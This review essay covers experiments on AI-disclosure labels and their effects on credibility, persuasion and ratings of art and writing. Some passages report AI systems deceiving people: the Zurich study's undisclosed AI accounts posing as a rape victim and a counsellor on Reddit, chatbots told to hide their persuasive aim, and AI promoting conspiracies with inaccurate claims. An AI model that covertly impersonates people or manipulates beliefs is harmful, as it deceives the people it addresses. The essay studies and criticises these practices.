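König and colleagues planned their sample around 0.2 standard deviations as the smallest effect of interest, so 0.2 is a natural limit for judging whether an effect is negligible. Their group sizes imply a 90% interval for the drop in trustworthiness from about 0.02 to 0.25, so the results do not rule out a drop large enough to matter by the study's own standard. The intervals for the other outcomes stay within the limit. For how well people thought they understood the text, for example, the interval runs from about −0.08 to 0.15. This is fairly good evidence that the label barely affected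 understanding, interest, willingness to share or intention to follow the advice.

Researchers should base the limit on the decision the study will inform. A value of 0.2 is only a convention for a "small" effect, and a health agency that reaches millions of people might care about an effect half that size. Researchers who choose the limit after seeing the interval can make almost any result pass.

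### What the label says

A label's effect depends on its wording. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, tested several labels on 7,579 Americans, using social media posts with misleading AI-generated images. In their first experiment, a label identifying the image as AI-generated lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations. A label describing the image as "altered, manipulated, or fabricated", with no mention of AI, lowered it by 0.27. The AI label had no clear effect on whether people said they would share the post, while the labels that didn't mention AI made them less willing to share it.

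The second experiment used a crossed design, but the researchers varied two parts of the label instead of the source. One part described how the image was made, and the other warned that it "could mislead people". A label with both the AI statement and the warning lowered belief by 0.34. The researchers found no sign that either part strengthened the other's effect.

Not all of these drops in belief should count as AI aversion. If a photograph is the only evidence that something happened, learning that AI generated it is a good reason to doubt the event. Learning that AI wrote a poem or a piece of advice is a much weaker reason to doubt its quality. Readers may also take "AI-generated" to mean more than it does. Wittenberg and colleagues cite earlier work in which people distrusted AI-labelled headlines because they assumed AI had produced the whole story without human involvement. Wang and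 colleagues' notice named ChatGPT, so their result may partly reflect opinions of that product.

The effect of a wording also depends on what people know about AI. Before the article, Wang and colleagues gave half their participants a short explanation of generative AI and its use in news. The accuracy penalty was roughly 0.24 points without the explanation and 0.08 with it. They had predicted the opposite, and this was one of several interactions they tested, so the result needs repeating. They suggest the explanation reduced "novelty shock". They ran the study in mid-2024, when about half of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI. If the penalty came from unfamiliarity, it should have shrunk since then.

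### When labels affect the items around them

So far, each label has affected only the item that carries it. Older research found that labels also change how people see the items around them. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) describes a 2019 study in which Jakesch and colleagues showed people identical human-written Airbnb host profiles and attributed them to AI or to humans. People trusted the profiles about as much when all were attributed to AI as when all were attributed to humans. Trust in the "AI" profiles fell only when people thought the set was mixed, which Jakesch and colleagues called the Replicant Effect.

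In 2020, Pennycook and colleagues reported a related problem with warnings on news. When only some stories carried a warning, people found the unmarked ones more credible, as if someone had checked them. This "implied truth effect" persisted even when the researchers explained the labelling policy, according to a literature review by Mitrevska and colleagues. In 2023, Horton and colleagues reported a contrast effect in art, where people saw more creativity in images labelled human-made when they compared them with images labelled AI-made. These findings predate today's familiarity with AI, so the effects may be larger or smaller now, but the mechanisms still matter for design.

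Evidence on AI labels and misinformation is mixed. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), participants who saw labelled AI images were more likely to believe misleading claims illustrated with human-made images. They may have taken the lack of an AI label as a sign that a claim was true. Altay and Gilardi had earlier found no such effect with AI-labelled headlines.

Spillover can make a label effect larger. Suppose that in one study each person sees only one kind of label, and "human" stories score 8 out of 10 while "AI" stories score 7. In a second study, people see both kinds side by side, and the scores are 9 and 6. The label effect is −1 in the first study and −3 in the second, and a third of the −3 comes from the higher score for the human stories. Both studies are sound, but the first resembles a website where everything comes from AI, and the second resembles a feed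 with both kinds of content.

To detect spillover, researchers can vary the mix as well as the label, showing some people a uniform set and others a mixed one. A platform testing a labelling policy should apply it to whole feeds, chosen at random, and compare them with feeds that have no labels. If it compares labelled and unlabelled posts within the same feed, any credibility the unlabelled posts gain from the policy will look like credibility the labelled ones lost. The platform may also miss that people have begun to believe more of the unlabelled falsehoods.

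### A study of faces

Nearly all the results above rely on what people report, so a lower rating may mean that a label changed their experience or only their answer. Mitrevska and colleagues looked for effects that are harder to control deliberately. They showed 30 people 240 faces, half photographs and half AI-generated, for four seconds each. Regardless of their true source, a third of the faces had no label, a third were labeled "Made with AI" and a third were labeled "Made by a human". As participants viewed the faces, the researchers tracked their eyes and recorded their EEG, the small voltage changes that brain activity produces at the scalp.

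They analysed three parts of the EEG signal. The N2, about 200 to 350 milliseconds after a face appears, is associated with noticing something unexpected. The P3, from 300 to 500 milliseconds, is associated with revising a first interpretation, and the late positive potential, from 400 to 800, with emotional significance. The true source made almost no difference to any of them. For the N2, the estimated difference was 0.01 microvolts, with a 95% credible interval from −0.08 to 0.11. (A credible interval is the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, given the data and the statistical model.)

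Labels seemed to matter more. The N2 was 0.19 microvolts larger for faces with a correct label than for unlabelled ones, and the P3 was 0.17 microvolts larger when the label contradicted the true source. The paper's interpretation is that people first notice a label and then react to the conflict. But both intervals include zero (−0.03 to 0.40 and −0.02 to 0.36), so the evidence from brain activity is suggestive at best. The late positive potential did not change with the label.

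The eye-tracking results are firmer. With a label, AI faces drew about 4% more fixations, which are moments when the eye rests on one spot, and each was about 5% shorter. Fixations on human faces also became shorter, but their number barely rose. Some of this may come from people reading the label, since it sat in a corner of the image and the researchers counted fixations anywhere on the image. But reading does not explain why the number rose mainly for AI faces. The two sets of faces also differed in background, clothing and smoothness of skin, so those differences may be the cause, rather than who or what made the pictures.

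The selection of faces also limits the study. In the preliminary study, 169 people rated 320 AI faces, and the researchers kept the 82 that looked most reliably artificial. They report using 120 AI faces in the main experiment, which is more than passed this screening. They nevertheless argue that viewers had no reliable cue to a face's source. If that were true, viewers could not have noticed when a label was wrong, and the P3 could not reflect a conflict between face and label. A stronger test would include AI faces that people mistake for photographs and photographs that they mistake for AI.

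The experiment adds to self-reports by providing evidence that labels change how people look at a face before anyone asks for their opinion. It cannot show whether people liked or trusted the face less, because brain responses and eye movements do not translate simply into liking or trust. The two kinds of measurement work best together, because a rating shows the direction of a judgment and measurements during viewing help show whether the label had an effect before the rating.

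### False labels and hidden AI

A third of the faces in that experiment were falsely labelled, yet the ethics committee fast-tracked it as a study without risks such as deception. Few people who had agreed to visit a laboratory would feel wronged by a mislabelled picture of a stranger. People are more likely to object when researchers hide an AI from them without their having agreed to take part, as researchers at the University of Zurich found in 2025.

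*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) summarizes an experiment on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters can award a "delta" to a commenter who shifts their view. The researchers report that from November 2024 to March 2025, their AI-run accounts commented on 1,061 posts without disclosing that AI wrote the comments. They randomly assigned each post to one of three versions of the AI. The first saw only the post. The second also received the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another AI had inferred from their posting history. The third had learned from past comments that earned deltas. The three versions earned deltas for 17%, 18% and 9% of their comments respectively, compared with 3% for ordinary human comments.

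The researchers argued that laboratory studies cannot establish how AI persuades in ordinary life, because paid participants know someone is watching them. People on this forum had asked for counterarguments, a researcher read every comment before it appeared, and the university's ethics committee had approved the plan. In a statement quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), they apologised for breaking the forum's ban on AI comments but said the subject was important enough to justify the study "even if it meant disobeying the rules".

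The moderators objected that nobody had asked them or their users. They also reported that the accounts had posed as, among others, a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, rejected the idea that deceiving people without consent was low-risk. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University pointed to damage to the forum, which depends on members trusting that they are arguing with people. SWI swissinfo.ch reported that a data protection official saw possible breaches of the law in the profiling.

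The university formally warned the lead researcher but declined to block publication, calling the risks minimal and the insights important. After Reddit's chief lawyer threatened legal action, the university said the results would not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*. The ethics committee plans stricter reviews and wants researchers to coordinate with online communities before experimenting on them.

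The design also weakens the argument from importance. The researchers randomized only which AI version replied. The human rate of 3% came from people who chose which posts to answer, while the AI system drafted 16 replies to each post and submitted the one that another model judged best. The researchers excluded more than half of the posts because those posts later disappeared from the forum, which could bias the rates if deletion depended on the comments. The study also had no openly labelled AI comments for comparison, so it cannot show how much the concealment mattered. Hiding the AI did not require all of the deception either. The AI could have argued its points without claiming to have survived a rape, and the version without personal data did about as well as the one with it.

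Other designs keep some of the realism. The moderators noted that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts. That approach involves no unwitting participants, but it doesn't capture the reactions of the people whose opinions the replies are meant to change. The moderators also said that they gladly help researchers who approach them first. With their agreement, researchers could invite members to join a study lasting several months in which some replies might come from AI and the researchers might conceal which. At the end, the researchers would tell each member which replies came from AI, correct any false claims and let people withdraw their data. The same approach works for surveys that use false labels. Participants consent in advance to possible deception about some details and learn the true source before leaving.

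Advance consent has two drawbacks. Volunteers may differ from other users, and a warning about deception makes people suspicious. Giving every group the same warning keeps the comparison between groups fair, but fewer people will take the AI for a person. In the second tram example, AI text raised support by 11 points when readers thought a person wrote it and by 7 when they thought an AI did. If the warning led a quarter of readers to realize that an AI wrote the text, the average effect would be 0.75 × 11 + 0.25 × 7 = 10 points, one point below the effect of fully covert use. Asking readers at the end who they thought wrote the text would let the researchers estimate that difference.

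## Whether knowing it is AI changes persuasion

The invented tram appeals lost some of their force when readers thought an AI had written them. If real political messages worked the same way, labelling laws would also weaken AI propaganda. But experiments on persuasion mostly find that an AI label makes little difference, and this finding holds up fairly well within limits. It does not follow that the influence must come from the substance of the arguments, although some readers draw that conclusion.

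### Labels on written arguments

Written messages allow a clean test because readers can believe that either an AI or a person wrote them. In a 2024 experiment published in 2026, Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They randomly assigned readers to be told that an expert AI model had written the message, that a human policy expert had, or nothing about its source. The messages moved views by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels made no significant difference to that shift, to how accurate people found the message or to whether they would share it.

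More than nine in ten of the labelled readers believed their label. If 92% did in each group and the rest believed the opposite, the share who thought an AI wrote the message would differ by 84 percentage points between the two groups. The effect of the belief would then be only about 1.2 times the effect of the label, so a small label effect here means a small effect of belief too.

The experiment can't show precisely how small the label's effect is, because each group had only about 530 people. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 20 points, which is a plausible assumption, the 95% interval around the label effect would extend about 2.4 points either way. A label that removed 2 of the 9.74 points, about a fifth of the persuasion, would probably have gone undetected. The experiment is still good evidence that the label doesn't cancel most of the persuasion.

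Both labels also described the source as an expert. People may mind an "expert AI model" less than plain "AI", so the result applies best to sources presented as experts.

### Chatbots presented as human experts

Boissin and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue against conspiracy theories and varied whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert. According to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), belief in the theories fell even among people who thought they were talking to a human expert. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr describe the chatbots as similarly persuasive in both groups.

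The chatbot's persuasiveness did not drop sharply when it passed for a person, which suggests that the effect didn't depend on AI seeming neutral and all-knowing. People who suspect human experts of being part of the plot might still defer to a machine with that image, but this deference would fade as they learned how often AI gets things wrong. AIhub concludes that compelling messages persuaded people, rather than belief in the authority of AI.

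That is reasonable, but a human expert has authority too, so the comparison shows only that AI's authority is not special. To find out whether authority matters at all, researchers would also need a group who thought they were chatting with an ordinary member of the public.

Other researchers have kept the source the same and changed the argument. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI could substantially raise or lower belief. Admiration for AI might have strengthened both effects, but it cannot explain why they went in opposite directions. Telling the AI to give only accurate information greatly reduced its power to promote conspiracies, which suggests that much of this power came from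 inaccurate claims.

### A label on an obvious chatbot

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran their trial in the last week of July 2026, just before the EU's disclosure rule took effect. Each of the 1,500 participants answered three questions about one policy, chatted for two to six rounds with a chatbot that argued for it, and answered the same questions again. The researchers instructed the chatbot to lead with facts, studies and expert opinion that the person was unlikely to know, and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. These instructions had proved the most persuasive in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025).

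Before the chat, the labelled group saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge and could not dismiss it for ten seconds. Afterwards, 97.8% remembered the label, so inattention cannot explain the result.

Support rose by 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 points with it. Almost all of this half-point gap comes from where people started. The labelled group began 1.7 points lower on the scale, and in this trial people tended to rise about 0.3 points more for each point lower they began. After the researchers adjusted for starting support, the estimated effect of the label was 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from −1.97 to 2.08.

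The equivalence test used fairly generous limits of 3.7 points, so a label that removed 3 points, nearly a quarter of the persuasion, would have counted as making no practical difference. The interval supports a stronger conclusion, because it extends to an effect of only about 2 points, or a sixth of the total shift. The label also made no practical difference to how warmly people felt towards the chatbot or how manipulative they found it.

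The trial precisely measured the effect of adding an AI label. It provides almost no evidence about the effect of believing that one is talking to an AI, because nearly everyone recognised the chatbot as AI even without the label. Gallegos and colleagues tested the effect of that belief, though less precisely, and the results of the two experiments support each other.

The 12.6 points measure the change from before the chat to after it, and the trial had no comparison group that skipped the persuasive conversation. Some of the rise could therefore come from answering the same questions twice or from wanting to please the researchers. The researchers also chose 60 policies on which earlier participants had been fairly easy to persuade, so that there would be some persuasion for a label to reduce. A chatbot arguing for a randomly chosen policy would probably persuade people less.

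### Telling people what the chatbot is for

The third group's card had the same badge, along with a warning that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion", the position it would argue for, and its actual instructions, including the one to hide its goal. After adjustment, this group's rise of 6.3 points was 6.8 points smaller than the rise in the group with only the label (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3).

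Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain the contrast with the persuasion knowledge model, which Friestad and Wright proposed in 1994. In this model, people gradually learn how advertisers, salespeople and politicians try to persuade them, and they become suspicious when they recognise an attempt. A disclosure triggers this suspicion only if it tells them something new. Nearly everyone in the trial already knew they were talking to an AI, but the disclosure that it had been instructed to change their minds without telling them was new information.

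Several measurements fit this account. On seven-point scales, people who saw the full disclosure scored 0.71 points higher on awareness of being persuaded than those who saw only the label, and 0.49 points higher on arguing back in their heads, but they were hardly angrier. They gave these answers after reporting their final opinion, so people whose opinion had barely changed might have inferred that they had been on guard. The messages people typed during the chat are better evidence on this point. In the full-disclosure group, 15.5% wrote something like "I disagree" or "not convinced", against about 7% in each of the other groups.

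Greater awareness may not fully explain why full disclosure halved the shift in opinion. All three groups knew that the chat was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, and the group without any label already averaged about 4.6 out of 7 on awareness. Full disclosure raised that average by little more than half a point. Perhaps learning that the chatbot had been told to hide its goal made people doubt its facts. The trial tested the card as a whole, so it cannot separate these possibilities.

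The card also told people what the experiment was about. Some may have kept their second answer close to their first to show they could not be swayed. The reduction was 0.25 standard deviations, about twice the average bound on demand effects that de Quidt and colleagues found in classic tasks. Demand effects could therefore plausibly explain part of the reduction, but probably not all of it.

Experiments in the United States had similar results. In the two studies in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), with final samples of 1,992 and 1,216, some participants read a warning before talking with an AI instructed to change their attitude or belief. Warnings reduced persuasion by about 46% (interval 33% to 58%). This estimate excludes one warning group because slightly uneven dropout might have biased its results, but including the group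 hardly changes the estimate. Warned participants could also guess what the researchers hoped to see, so the similar results don't show how much of the reduction came from participants giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

"Roughly half" is uncertain in the British trial because it has no group without persuasion. If support would have risen by 2 points just from asking people twice, the persuasion effect would be 10.6 points without disclosure and 4.3 with it, a cut of about 60%. The warning was also new to people. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that it could weaken as users get used to seeing it, in which case a trial of first encounters overstates its lasting protection.

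### Lower ratings, unchanged opinions

Studies of news seem to have produced different results. Wang and colleagues report that Altay and Gilardi found in 2024 that people doubted headlines labelled as AI-generated and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or a human had written them. Other early experiments found no effect on credibility or quality. Many of these studies used volunteers from online panels, who may react to AI differently from other people.

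Wang and colleagues avoided that problem by drawing their 3,861 British adults from a panel recruited through randomly selected addresses. The ChatGPT notice made the article on universal basic income seem less accurate and reduced people's interest in learning more about the policy by 0.10 points on a four-point scale. Support for the policy barely differed, at 0.02 points lower on a five-point scale, and general worry about online misinformation did not change. The researchers take these results as a sign that labels need not weaken policy messages.

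The study's design cannot quite show whether the label reduced persuasion. It measured support only after participants had read an article, and it had no comparison group that read nothing, so we don't know whether the articles changed any minds. If they didn't, there was no persuasion for the label to reduce. The label also came at the end of the article, after readers had taken in the arguments, so it could affect how they judged the arguments but not how closely they read them.

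A label might also visibly lower ratings but not support for a simpler reason. A small drop in perceived accuracy should cause an even smaller drop in support, which may be too small to detect. The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.16 points, and the result for support implies a 95% interval from a fall of about 0.11 points to a rise of 0.06. The headline result suggests no link between the two, but the interval does not rule out a strong one, in which support fell by about two-thirds of a point for every point of perceived accuracy lost.

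Still, there are good reasons to expect an AI label to affect ratings and opinions differently. Someone can distrust a source and still be persuaded by one of its points. Rating an article for accuracy prompts people to think about who wrote it, whereas a question about basic income draws on their existing views about tax, work and fairness. Wang and colleagues suggest that such settled views respond less to a single label.

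Costello and colleagues found a clearer split within one set of conversations, where people's approval of the AI was a misleading guide to its influence. People whose AI had promoted a conspiracy rated the AI as more informative and collaborative than people whose AI had argued against one, and came away trusting AI more. Yet arguing against conspiracies produced more of the large changes in belief. It also had a large effect on the mock social media posts people wrote afterwards, while promoting conspiracies had little.

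A gap in ratings between human-labelled and AI-labelled text can also mislead, because the human label may have caused it. In *Label Over Logic?*, 505 people in the United States judged the logic of 32 news comments, half of which contained a fallacy such as "we have always done it this way". Each person saw all the comments with the same label or with no label. On a five-point scale, the flawed comments averaged 3.35 when labelled human-written, 2.53 when labelled AI-written and 2.40 with no label. Sound comments scored about the same in all three conditions.

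People judged flawed comments labelled as AI much as they judged flawed comments with no label, while the human label made bad reasoning look better. The difference between the first two numbers is therefore not strong evidence of AI aversion. People who saw comments labelled as human-written, or as human-written with AI help, also finished about three minutes sooner on average, which is consistent with less careful checking. The study did not measure whether anyone came to agree with a comment. If less checking does lead to more agreement, the danger is AI text that passes for human writing, and labelling AI text would help mainly by removing the advantage of seeming human.

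### Does the influence come from the arguments?

The case for a substantive influence starts from the correct premise that if people change their minds equally whether or not they think a source is AI, the change does not depend on that belief. In that case, an honestly labelled comparison of AI with human persuaders comes close to comparing what each produced.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans (0.02 standard deviations). That average describes few of the individual studies well, because about three-quarters of the variation between their results reflected real differences rather than chance. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the models tested ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7.

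More recent systems do better. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with professional canvassers, champion debaters and others in 18,978 conversations. The AI was reliably more persuasive, though coached experts could match it when its replies were limited to human speed and length. That exception is consistent with the AI's advantage coming from the amount of information it can supply.

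People's other beliefs about a chatbot can affect how much it persuades them, even if knowing it is AI matters little. In the British trial, the chatbot had the same instructions in every group and its messages were about equally long, but it persuaded people half as much when a card told them its purpose. Opinion in the other two groups therefore moved partly because of the arguments and partly because people were willing to take them at face value, and the card removed much of that willingness.

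A label can also show no effect because two opposing effects cancel out. Suppose that knowing a message comes from AI makes it more interesting, which raises persuasion by 2 points, but also makes readers trust it less, which lowers persuasion by 2 points. The net effect is zero. If the interest fades within a year and the distrust does not, the same label on the same message will then lower persuasion by 2 points. The experiments by Gallegos and colleagues and by Boissin and colleagues do not rule this out, because each compares only the overall results of different beliefs about the source.

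The larger gap is that comparing labelled and unlabelled groups can't detect novelty that doesn't depend on the label. Few people have discussed railway funding or school meals with a partner who answers every objection within seconds, cites studies and never gets tired or cross. That may hold their attention whether or not they see an "AI" label, and perhaps even if they think a human expert is typing. If so, both groups get the same boost from novelty, and subtracting one group's result from the other's removes it. The 12.6 and 13.1 points in the British trial could come entirely from good arguments, or 7 points could come from arguments and about 6 from novelty. The difference between the groups would be the same either way.

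Experiments that change the content give better evidence of its role. Costello and colleagues required accuracy, and in 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues told chatbots to concentrate on information. The latter instructions made the chatbots more informative and more persuasive, according to Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, but could also make them less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under those instructions, compared with 78% under others. Influence can therefore come from what the AI says even when some of it is false.

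Even these experiments don't rule out a novelty effect, because novelty may multiply the effect of content instead of adding to it. Suppose a fact-filled chat moves first-time users by 10 points and a vaguer one moves them by 6. If regular users pay half as much attention, the same chats move them by 5 and 3, so the advantage of facts shrinks from 4 points to 2. A researcher who tested only first-time users would correctly conclude that content matters but would overestimate its effect on regular users by a factor of two. Adding or removing an AI label would not reveal the error. The researcher would have to vary how familiar people are with persuasive chatbots, or follow the same people as they become familiar.

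## How AI labels change judgments of art and writing

An AI label can lower people's ratings of a poem even if it barely affects their support for a railway policy. An argument about railway funding is as strong as its facts, whoever wrote it. But people may value a poem or painting partly for who made it, so the label can matter even to someone who likes every line of a poem.

### Pictures, and what an age gap shows

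In *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, De Rooij (2025) pooled experiments that compared people's responses to art they believed came from AI with responses to art that was labelled human-made or unlabelled. The measures fall into three groups. By convention, an effect of around 0.2 standard deviations is "small" and one of around 0.5 is "moderate".

| Part of the experience | Typical ratings | Studies | Effect sizes | Pooled effect of the AI label |
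|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Colour, shape | 6 | 16 | Small, negative |
| Emotion and value | Beauty, awe, liking | 27 | 94 | Small, negative |
| Meaning | Creativity, profundity, skill | 26 | 49 | Moderate, negative |

Results varied so much between studies that de Rooij doubts the penalty is a fixed feature of how people see art. Online experiments found a larger penalty than those in laboratories and galleries. Art with recognisable subjects received a smaller penalty on meaning than abstract art, but a larger one on emotion. Many of the experiments also presented AI as an artist working alone. Interviewed in *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive* (Dolan, 2026), de Rooij pointed out that artists mostly use AI as a material, so these experiments may have provoked stronger reactions than real exhibitions would.

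The penalty was also larger among older participants. De Rooij takes this as a sign of a possible generational shift and suggests that resistance to AI may fade as resistance to photography did. That may be right, but an age gap alone can't show it, because the same gap could appear if people grow fonder of human craft as they age. Suppose that in 2024, 20-year-olds mark AI art down by 0.1 standard deviations and 60-year-olds by 0.5. If each generation keeps its attitude for life, the 60-year-olds of 2064 will mark it down by only 0.1. If attitudes change with age instead, they will mark it down by 0.5, and the average penalty will stay the same.

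The gap could also come from how researchers recruit participants. If online samples are older than the students who visit laboratories, and online studies find larger penalties for some other reason, the larger penalties will look like an effect of age. In Zehnle and colleagues' wider collection of consumer studies, the average age of a sample made no detectable difference.

Even a true generational shift would not be habituation, because no individual would have changed. To test whether the penalty for AI labels is fading, researchers need to show comparable works and labels to people of the same ages in different years. They need to follow the same people over time to learn whether individuals get used to AI art.

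### Sixteen experiments on creative writing

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, run between March 2023 and June 2024. In the basic design, everyone read a poem or story that ChatGPT had written. Some were told so, and others were told that a person had written it, usually "a participant in a prior study". According to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, disclosing the AI lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, which would take a story from 5 out of 7 to about 4.7. *The authenticity penalty*, a summary for publishers, puts the effect at 0.24 standard deviations and reports that it was negative and significant in 14 of the 16 experiments.

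The researchers tried many ways to remove the AI-label penalty. They varied the narrator, the emotional tone and the form, and swapped human characters for animals, aliens and robots. They told some readers to judge coherence instead of artistry. They had people read articles about the emotional or intellectual abilities of AI, which changed beliefs about AI but not the penalty. They also gave the AI a name, a gender and a portrait. A few of these changes seemed to matter once. Alien characters shrank the penalty in one experiment but not in the next, and humanising the AI made it worse in one experiment but not in two repeats. With that many attempts, some will appear to have an effect by chance, so repeating the experiments was worthwhile.

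The last experiment used prize-winning short stories from 2018 to 2022, which people had presumably written without AI. Calling a story AI-generated lowered its appeal by 0.393 points, and calling it the work of a person using an AI model lowered it by 0.390. Poor AI writing therefore can't explain the penalty. Readers also gave no visible credit for the person's share of the work.

Creators seem to expect this. In the experiments reported in *The Indirect Disclosure Effect*, people made pictures with an image generator. When they expected their use of AI to be disclosed, most left the picture-making to the machine because they feared that audiences would not recognise their part in it. A labelling rule can therefore change the works themselves, an effect that experiments with fixed texts cannot measure.

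Most of this evidence consists of ratings, which people give with no money at stake. In one experiment, Raj and colleagues let 864 people give up a 10-cent bonus to read another sample, and the AI label had no detectable effect on that choice. The label also had no clear overall effect on appeal in that experiment, so this is weak evidence that labels lower people's ratings without changing their choices. Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI* describes a working paper in which disclosure reduced what listeners would pay for AI music, mainly among pop fans.

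### Authenticity and effort

The leading explanation is that readers find AI writing less authentic. A mediation analysis of eight experiments estimated how much of the label's effect on ratings came through perceived authenticity. The label lowered ratings by 0.327 points in total, and the analysis attributed 0.292 of those points to lower perceived authenticity. The remaining 0.034 was not statistically significant.

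Perceived authenticity seems to account for nearly 90% of the penalty, but the researchers randomised only the label, not how authentic the story felt. Someone who dislikes a story may mark it down on every question, including the one about authenticity. In the experiment with prize-winning stories, adjusting for either the author's perceived emotional abilities or their perceived cognitive abilities also removed the penalty. The three measures must overlap heavily, since they cannot each separately account for the whole penalty. Authenticity is the best supported of the three because it accounted for the penalty in every experiment that measured it. A direct test would keep the AI label and vary the authenticity, for example by telling some readers that the story retells a real event from the life of the person who prompted it.

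Perceived effort is the main rival explanation for the effect of AI labels. In 2004, Kruger and colleagues showed that people rate poems and paintings more highly when they believe the work took longer, which they called the effort heuristic. An AI label makes a work look almost effortless. In *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), people read one of two stories of about 200 words, both written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and guessed how long the author had spent. The typical guess was 148 minutes when the story was credited to a fictitious American writer, 75 minutes when no author was named, and 6 minutes when it was credited to Claude.

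Readers who guessed that a story took longer to write also enjoyed it more, even among those who knew the author was an AI. Yet the AI label cut these guesses by a factor of more than 20 and barely changed average enjoyment. If believing that the author worked hard strongly increased enjoyment, the label should have lowered enjoyment noticeably. Something else about the label may have offset the loss, or enjoying a story may lead people to assume that someone worked hard on it.

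### Did fading novelty enlarge the penalty?

Raj and colleagues call the penalty persistent, meaning that it recurred across their experiments. They did not follow readers over time, so they did not measure whether one person's reaction lasts. Their work covers 15 months in which ChatGPT went from a novelty to a widely known product, and the earliest experiment looks different from the later ones.

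In March 2023, 1,342 people read poems about impermanence, regret or memory, credited to ChatGPT or to "a poet". One analysis found lower ratings for the AI label, while another found no significant effect. The researchers trace the disagreement to the methods: one analysis averaged over all the poems, and the other estimated the label's effect for a single reference version. A later experiment with 2,753 people found a clear penalty on all three ratings. Raj and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the change:

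- The texts differed. The first experiment used abstract free verse, and the later one used narrative prose.
- The AI had improved. The later stories came from GPT-4, and readers may react differently to a label on better writing.
- The novelty of ChatGPT had worn off.

According to the last explanation, early curiosity about ChatGPT offset some of the aversion, which showed more clearly once the curiosity had gone. In the formula for measured effects, the novelty term would have shrunk while the aversion term remained. This differs from the usual expectation that aversion is a reaction to something unfamiliar and will fade.

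The experiments also differed in a way the researchers don't list. The human author was "a poet" in the first experiment and an earlier participant in the later one. Comparison with a poet should, if anything, have made the AI look worse, so this difference is unlikely to explain the weaker early result.

It is also doubtful that the penalty grew. *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023), an early version of this work that Raj withdrew in June 2024, reported March effects of 0.14 to 0.18 standard deviations. With 1,342 people, the 95% interval around each effect extends about 0.11 in either direction, so each interval includes the later average of 0.24. The early version also reported hints of a smaller penalty among people familiar with AI tools, and suggested that the penalty might shrink as familiarity spread. Across the full set of experiments, however, familiarity made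 no consistent difference.

Showing new readers the same six poems with the same two labels would be a cheap way to help settle the matter. A larger penalty for the AI label than in 2023 would fit the idea that novelty had been hiding aversion, and a smaller one would suggest that aversion is fading. The existing experiments stopped in June 2024, so they don't show how readers in 2026 respond to the labels.

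### A near-zero average

Todasco and Cesare found no reliable penalty for the AI label. On a combined seven-point rating, their stories averaged 4.72 under the human name, 4.52 under Claude's and 4.37 with no author. The 0.20 gap between the human and AI labels has a 95% interval from about 0.24 in the AI's favour to 0.64 in the human's. A 6.2% penalty would be about 0.29 points, which is within that range, so the experiment does not contradict Raj and colleagues. As Todasco and Cesare acknowledge, the 254 people they analysed were too few to detect a penalty of this size.

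They also excluded 43 of their 300 recruits for failing to recall who the author was. This failure was most common among people who read one particular story under the human name. Excluding the 43 may have undone some of the balance from randomisation.

The label's effect varied with readers' attitudes to AI. For every standard deviation by which readers felt more positive about AI, their willingness to recommend the story rose by 1.17 points if it carried Claude's name and 0.39 if it carried the human's. Combined with the group averages, these slopes imply that a reader one standard deviation below the average attitude would favour the human-labelled story by about 1.1 points, while a reader one standard deviation above it would favour the AI-labelled story by 0.4 or 0.5. Todasco and Cesare describe readers with opposite attitudes as moving in opposite directions. The evidence is stronger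 for the sceptics' preference. Among the enthusiasts, it is safer to conclude that the gap disappears, because a preference of under half a point could easily be chance in groups this small.

An average like this depends on the audience. A label that greatly lowers readers' opinions of work in a poetry journal might not lower them at all in a science fiction magazine whose readers love AI. The average could also change over the years as the mix of sceptics and enthusiasts in the population changes, even if each group keeps reacting as it does now.

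### Marking AI down or humans up

The gap in ratings known as the "AI penalty" sometimes comes from the human label rather than the AI label, as with the flawed news comments in *Label Over Logic?*. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025), 178 people rated music labelled as AI-made, labelled as a film soundtrack or not labelled. Average liking was 2.87 with the AI label, 2.89 with no label and 3.15 with the soundtrack label. The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label, so nearly all of the gap came from higher ratings for music labelled as a soundtrack. Ratings of emotional intensity did not differ reliably. The soundtrack label implies professional film music as well as a human composer, so the higher liking can't be attributed to human authorship alone.

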